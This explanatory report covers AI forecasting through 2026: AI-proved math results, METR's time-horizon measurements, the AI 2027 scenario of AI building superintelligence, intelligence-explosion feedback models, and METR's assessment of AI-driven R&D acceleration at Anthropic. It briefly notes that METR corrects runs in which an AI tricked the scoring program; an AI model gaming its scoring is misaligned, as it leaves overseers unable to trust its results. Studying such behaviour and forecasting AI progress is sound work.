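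The first major result came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this qualitatively different from solving Olympiad problems, because the problem was prominent and experts had missed the model's construction. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician writes that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation".

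On 8 September OpenAI announced that its AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the agents proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow does not always stay smooth. A smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can create a vortex that shrinks and speeds up until, after a finite time, its speed becomes infinite, although its energy stays finite. This is a singularity in the same mathematical sense as von Foerster's infinite population.

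On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

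The researchers' median of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late. The accuracy of other forecasts depends on their wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The Navier–Stokes proof came three months later, but journals can take years to review a long proof, so the date that counts for the question will be later than the date of the proof.

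### Why proof was easier to automate than forecasters assumed

Many forecasters seem to have judged a problem's difficulty by how long people had failed to solve it. Todd had also expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. It mattered more that a computer can check a proof and that a failed attempt uses only computing time.

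Lean, a programming language created by Leonardo de Moura, makes the checking possible. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that formal proofs become easier to write as Lean's shared library of theorems grows, because later proofs can use those theorems. By September 2026 mathematicians were waiting for Lean to check their proofs before announcing results. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working with Alpöge on fluid equations, held back one theorem because its check had not finished.

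A simple example shows why a reliable checker matters so much. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 percent,

and the expected number of correct proofs is five. If a human referee read all 5,000 and wrongly accepted only 1 percent of the bad ones, about 50 false proofs would get through with the five good ones. Lean rejects the false proofs, so the search can be as large as the budget allows. The same kind of checking helps in training, because a developer can reward a model for correct answers on millions of problems without paying anyone to mark them.

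According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at the same time and found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They produced around 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 2,000 years to read that much. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

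The agents did the mathematics, but people still made important choices about where to search. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, telling some to look for a proof and others for a disproof. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

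*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* considers whether AI might be limited to proofs that an expert could find with only a few hints. It replies that people also struggle to find proofs that need a long series of hints. Such a limit would therefore protect mathematicians for long only if AI were much less efficient than people at searching through possible hints. The author bet in May that progress was not about to level off, and results that autumn supported him.

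AI still fails on most open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI can now solve a typical well-defined research problem about 90 percent of the time, judging by the hardest part of FrontierMath, whose answers are known. Of the 49 previously unsolved problems it also covers, AI alone had solved five by autumn 2026, and people working with AI had solved another five. These ten included six of the 22 problems that mathematicians had graded as only moderately interesting and one of the three graded as breakthroughs. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the problems people consider most important are the hardest for AI.

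Even this sample favours AI, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project selects open problems whose solutions a computer can verify. One success was a polynomial that mathematicians had sought for decades, whose symmetries form a group called M₂₃. Such a polynomial is very hard to find but routine to check. Much mathematical work, such as choosing good questions and explaining why a theorem is true, can't be checked this way. Reading 17 million lines of code would teach people little about prime numbers. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) quotes the view that mathematics exists only in a living community that spreads understanding, which would make a checked proof only part of the work.

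### Small effects on the economy

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now, and none has appeared. The AI Digest respondents overestimated the public reaction. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6 percent.

AI revenue can grow fast while its effect on the economy stays small. Annual sales of $100 billion are about a third of 1 percent of United States output. If they tripled every year, they would reach about 3 percent in two years, so the small effect today is weak evidence about the effect in the 2030s. However, that growth would require firms to find far more work that AI can do reliably, and a benchmark score does not show how much of that work exists.

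### What this means for AGI dates

Whether these results should bring AGI dates forward depends on how closely success at mathematics is linked to success at other tasks. Suppose someone put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 30 percent. If they think AI was ten times as likely to settle Navier–Stokes in 2026 if AGI is that near as if it isn't, the news should raise their estimate to 81 percent. If they think it was only twice as likely, their estimate should rise to 46 percent. People who agree on every fact in this section can therefore disagree widely about AGI.

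The surveys give a reason to prefer the weaker link. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047. A year later, the median date for AI solving a famous mathematical problem was about 2054. The respondents apparently thought the proof would be harder than AGI, but it came first, while AI still could not do many ordinary jobs. In 2023, Alexander also found almost no correlation between the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones and the order in which it did.

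Skill at forecasting benchmarks does not show whose AGI date to trust either. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise just as quickly, but think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and give quick, clear feedback, unlike managing a hospital or a research programme. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether the reasoning abilities behind these gains will carry over to other fields, because most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

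Software is the most important field where the link is probably strong. Programs can be tested automatically, much as Lean checks proofs, and AI research consists largely of writing and testing programs. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence that AI will speed up its own development than that it will soon do every job. AI can't meet a strict definition of AGI until it has even the abilities it is slowest to acquire, and it acquired mathematical ability relatively early.

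## 2025 to August 2026: dating AGI by the length of tasks AI can finish

A benchmark score stops at 100 percent, so forecasters cannot extrapolate it to machines far more capable than today's. In March 2025 METR, the nonprofit whose estimates the LEAP panel forecasts, proposed a measure with no upper limit. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) rated AI systems by the length of the software tasks they could finish, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Forecasters soon extended the trend in task length to months or years to estimate when AI could replace programmers.

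### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI finishes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Collect tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest take many hours.
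2. Pay professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would.
3. Run the AI six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores.
4. Fit a curve to the success rate against task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50 or 80 percent.

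The curve is logistic, like the S-curve for benchmark scores, but it falls as tasks get longer. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, then

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β,

where h is the 50 percent horizon and β measures how sharply success falls with length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so (137/25)^β = 4 and β is about 0.815. The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour task. It would put the 99 percent horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons, partly because measuring them would take a large number of very short tasks.

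The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, and AI usually finishes them several times faster. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The measurements from 2025 and 2026

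The first paper put the 50 percent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at about 50 minutes. It found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), added OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the estimates in January 2026, after METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The table gives the revised values and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) reported in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, had joined METR by then.

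| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

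After the revision, the estimated doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate since 2023 had been 165 days on the old tasks, so changing some of the tasks shortened it by about 20 percent. The revision also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55 percent, though the model was the same.

The error ranges widened in 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of its tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people successfully on only five of those and estimated the length of the rest. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

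METR addressed this in November 2026 by adding much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so the result was near the top of her range.

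### How robust is the trend?

Two statistical reviews tested the trend in autumn 2026. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including the attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move a forecast date by only about five months if each doubling takes four months. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the trend itself.

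Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was in the easier range, so it may exaggerate how fast AI was improving. The later growth was above that range. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from one hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling every 3.7 months.

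### Extending the trend to a year of work

Suppose the best AI had an 80 percent horizon of three hours in April 2026. This is a rough figure. Dividing 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks could then measure reliably, by the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons gives about the same. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and the number of doublings between the two is

log₂(2,000/3) ≈ 9.4.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a year of work after about 38 months, in mid-2029. A doubling time of seven months delays that to late 2031, after 66 months.

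Some forecasters expect the doublings themselves to get shorter. If the first takes d months and each one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months.

If the first doubling takes 4 months (d = 4) and each one after it is 10 percent shorter than the last (r = 0.9), 9.4 doublings take about 25 months, compared with 38 months if every doubling takes 4. The table shows both cases, along with one in which each doubling is 10 percent longer than the last.

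| Growth from April 2026 | Tasks of one working year | Tasks of three working years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | October 2031 | September 2032 |
| Doubling every 4 months | June 2029 | December 2029 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10 percent shorter | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10 percent longer | February 2031 | June 2032 |

Tripling the required length adds only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling. The growth rate affects the date far more. In the third row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in August 2029, as the population did in von Foerster's formula.

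Uncertainty about where the trend starts can also shift the dates by more than a year. The error range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months at four months per doubling. All of these dates are for AI that can do long software tasks, a much narrower ability than AGI.

### AI 2027 and its model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned such a trend into a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 scenario correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and US limits on chip exports. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over the company's programming and then helps it build superintelligence, all in 2027. In one ending the race to build more capable AI continues, and in the other it slows down.

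Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the other 50 percent divided thinly among later years and the possibility that it never arrives. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is a 75 percent chance that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027.

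The forecast behind the scenario was about an AI that could take over a company's programming. Its authors now define this as an Automated Coder, an AI for which a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. At the end of 2025 they replaced their original calculation with the AI Futures Model, which dates the Automated Coder as follows:

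1. Estimate how the time horizon rises with effective compute, which is the computing used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.
2. Choose the 80 percent horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
3. Work out how much effective compute that horizon requires.
4. Project when the leading company will have that much, allowing for limits on chips and staff, and for the help that AI already gives to researchers.

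The model then estimates how much automated programmers would speed up research, and how soon that research would produce an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such a system, called Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is the model's definition of AGI. This definition sets a high threshold for cognitive work but excludes manual labour.

### How the authors' dates moved

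Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out, and by November 2025 he was saying around 2030. In 2026, he and his co-authors moved their dates earlier. The table gives their medians for the Automated Coder.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

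Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. METR's revised data showed faster growth, and new models had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut was a judgment rather than a measurement, and at four months per doubling it brings his date forward by about six months, roughly a third of the total shift.

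By August the authors wanted a method that did not depend on choosing a horizon, and Lifland and colleagues added two, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. In the simple version of the uplift method, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

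5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

and gives a date of May 2028.

The estimate of current uplift is the weakest input. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, but people may overestimate how much a tool helps them. An uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 moves it to autumn 2027.

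All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors found mildly encouraging. But the methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs to each and already had dates in mind.

The forecasters also disagreed widely about how late the Automated Coder could arrive, which their medians do not show. Kokotajlo gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland gave it the same chance by October 2070. The third author, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029 and a 90 percent date of January 2050. All these forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a law or an agreement would not show that the dates were wrong. The forecasters revised their dates again in November 2026.

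### Progress compared with the scenario

*AI 2027* made many dated numerical predictions, so its authors could check how fast events were following the story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured this as a pace, where 100 percent means that events are on schedule and 50 percent means that they take twice as long. They estimated the overall pace at about 65 percent in February 2026 and, with more data, about 75 percent by July. In August they gave a range of 70 to 90 percent.

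The result varied a lot between predictions. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

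At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence, which the scenario expected to take a year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, which moves the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65 percent figure is a useful check on the scenario's early part but weak evidence about the later part, because the 2025 predictions covered ordinary commercial progress, while reaching superintelligence depends on AI speeding up its own development, which the scenario placed later.

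The authors were also grading their own predictions, and some items required their own estimates. They found the speed-up of AI research behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how large it was at the start. They chose to average over groups of related predictions, which gave a less favorable figure than the 75 percent that averaging over single predictions would have given in February.

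### The argument over the shape of the curve

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the original *AI 2027* model. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 10 percent less time than the one before. On that curve the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling, however short it is today, so the model could produce a near date almost regardless of what AI could currently do. Titotal also argued that the curve fitted past data badly and that *AI 2027* gave no adequate reason for choosing its form.

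Titotal also noticed that the curve in a graph the authors had shared did not match their model, and they later confirmed the mistake. The published curve reached an 80 percent horizon of about four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes that August. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, real progress was 66 percent as fast as the published curve but 104 percent as fast as a typical run of the model. Both the people who thought the time horizons had refuted *AI 2027* and those who had found the steep curve persuasive were relying on a graph that was drawn incorrectly.

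The forecast still assumes that doublings will get shorter. An AI that could do everything people can do would be able to finish tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Going from a one-year task to a two-year task also plausibly requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to two.

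This argument does not show when the speed-up starts, and the data do not settle it. METR found that steady doubling fitted the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. The doubling time has since fallen, which is consistent with the argument. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But a single change to a faster steady rate, for example because companies adopted better training methods, would look much the same. The figure of 3.6 months from November 2026 is no shorter than the 89 days METR reported in January for growth since 2024, though the tasks were different. In the AI Futures Model, changing the assumption about how quickly the doublings shorten can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

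### No agreed task length for AGI

Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, let alone AGI. Lifland and colleagues list this among the method's "huge weaknesses" and say it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Besides finishing assignments, a company's programmers decide what to build, remember why earlier decisions were made, and notice when a plan no longer makes sense. An AI might fail at these even if it could complete a well-specified task of any length.

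However, an AI may not need a long horizon to replace programmers. People divide most year-long projects into tasks of days or weeks, so a horizon of one month might be enough if the AI could also manage the division of the work. A month is about 167 working hours, which is 5.8 doublings from three hours. If each doubling takes four months, AI would reach that horizon in March 2028.

The people METR pays to time its tasks are new to each one, so their times resemble those of a new employee or an outside contractor. A 40-hour horizon therefore means roughly a week of work for a newcomer, which someone who already knows the project might finish in a day or two.

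AGI also requires more than programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in other fields too, but from different starting levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years if both double every four months. If the field improves more slowly than software, the gap keeps growing.

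### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and require no dealings with other people, and a program checks the result. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so this weakness is an obstacle to moving from automated programming to automated research.

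OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which uses figures from the company's own research staff, estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of the programming needed to run models for users.

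In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared data of this kind from OpenAI and Google with the benchmark trend. Naam used an index that combines many benchmarks to estimate METR horizons for the models the companies were using. At 80 percent success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as the horizon on Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies. For the best models as of 1 September, Naam's method gave a METR horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes.

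The effect on the date is large but limited if AI improves at real work as fast as it does on the benchmark. Going from 12 minutes in October 2026 to a working year takes 13.3 doublings, which gives a date of early 2031 if each doubling takes four months and mid-2034 if each takes seven. Naam argues that even these dates would be too early, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

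The gap may be narrower than this. Naam's METR horizons are estimates, in a range where direct measurements were unreliable. An 80 percent horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that are impossible as described, an objection Naam takes up in a reply to critics. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible, the AI has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if a quarter are impossible, it can't reach 80 percent at all. As agents improve, researchers probably also give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is.

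OpenAI's own figures for tasks of two to four hours also suggest faster growth than Naam describes. The success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent in seven months, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.85. If success falls with task length as sharply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the horizon grew about 3.6-fold over that period, a doubling time of just under four months. This conversion is rough, and it tracks the length of tasks that agents complete about half the time, whereas Naam measures reliability. Both findings could be right if the length of tasks agents can do is growing faster than their reliability on short ones, in which case people would still need to check their work.

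In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a broader test that gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Reviewers judge whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. The median project had taken a person about 11.5 hours. The best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of the projects. In April 2026 AI was still failing at more than 95 percent of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

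GPT-6 Astra's two results show that a METR horizon can be a poor guide to performance at other work. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as GPT-5's, a 40-hour horizon implies that it should succeed at about 73 percent of 11.5-hour tasks, but it succeeded at only about 21 percent of the freelance projects. Those projects were messier than METR's tasks and often required good visual judgment, so the two results measure different abilities.

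The fast rise counts against Naam's view that AI improves slowly at real work. The success rate went from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months, which means the odds of success doubled almost five times, and most of that growth came after April 2026. But a freelance project has a written brief and a finished product that a reviewer can judge, so it is easier to train AI for than a job with neither.

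## Autumn 2026: evidence that AI speeds up its own development, and forecasts for 2027

In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that better machines would design still better ones, but he gave no way to tell how strong that feedback must be to produce an explosion. Researchers have since reduced the question to a single number, usually called r. In November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Within three weeks, several well-known forecasters had moved their dates earlier, while others explained why they would not.

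### A feedback model with one number

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays fixed. Let S be the software's ability, measured by the amount of research it does in a month on those chips, and let E be the total research effort so far. If S doubles r times whenever E doubles, then S is proportional to E^r.

To double S once more, E has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But the software is now twice as able, so it supplies effort twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

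2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is greater than 1, the doublings get shorter and their total length is finite, as in von Foerster's hyperbola. If r is exactly 1, they all take the same time. If r is less than 1, AI keeps improving but takes longer over each doubling.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings multiply ability by about a thousand.

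| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to the formula's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 percent shorter | 40 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 75 months | 110 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | No limit |
| 0.7 | 35 percent longer | About 53 years | No limit |

No real system would reach infinity, because r would fall as the software neared the best that the hardware allows. The useful figure is how much growth happens before then. An r of 1.2 is enough for an explosion in the mathematical sense, but a thousandfold gain would still take six years.

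### Published estimates of r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) concluded from past progress in AI algorithms that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In a follow-up that year, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with 1.2 in the middle. Spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, that range puts about 58 percent of the probability above 1. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that fully automating the research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

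The range is wide because nobody has good records of either quantity. Researchers can estimate how much less computing a new algorithm needs, but they have to guess how much effort went into finding it. The computing available for experiments also grew along with the number of researchers, so crediting all the progress to the researchers makes r too high. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose development is unusually well documented. At that value, the feedback would have been too weak to keep progress accelerating, though one chess program is weak evidence about language models.

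### Measuring the help that AI gives to programmers

Before autumn 2026, evidence on how much AI helped its developers was contradictory. A METR trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers took about 20 percent longer when they used AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR could not simply repeat the trial with newer tools. Programmers had become more reluctant to work without AI, and METR could no longer tell how long each task took those who ran several AI agents at once.

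By contrast, Anthropic's own figures suggested that AI was speeding up its development work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code of the same quality implies that researchers were getting more than twice as much done, even if coding is only part of their job. His colleagues disagreed about the assumptions. Tom's Hardware reported Anthropic's results from a recurring test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic had audited these figures, which the company published days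 after it filed to sell shares to the public.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An outside assessment with access to internal data could settle some of this. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had "employee-like access" to the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed on 5 November. The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

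*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, but did see test scores for those models, figures on each stage of training, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks to compare models even after some tests become too easy. Scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

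Other reasonable ways of handling the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, some of the apparent acceleration comes from underrating those earlier models.

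The scores of recent unreleased models fit poorly with the view that progress has been steady apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could hold that view. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

All of this concerns well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarised the finding by saying that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is broader than METR's claim, because METR was unsure how far the benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work.

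### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can improve its models faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as hiring, a good idea or more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, "perhaps" about 80 percent.

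The speed-up came from people working with AI, and METR did not find that AI was running the research. Models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without help, although researchers described "signs of life".

The public cannot check the 80 percent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's stated reason, that this information could accelerate other developers, is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment where the evidence matters most, as METR itself said. METR also disclosed that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, and that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic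 during talks with the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements gives some reason to trust METR's independence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, the company gave a central estimate of just under 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public.

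The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

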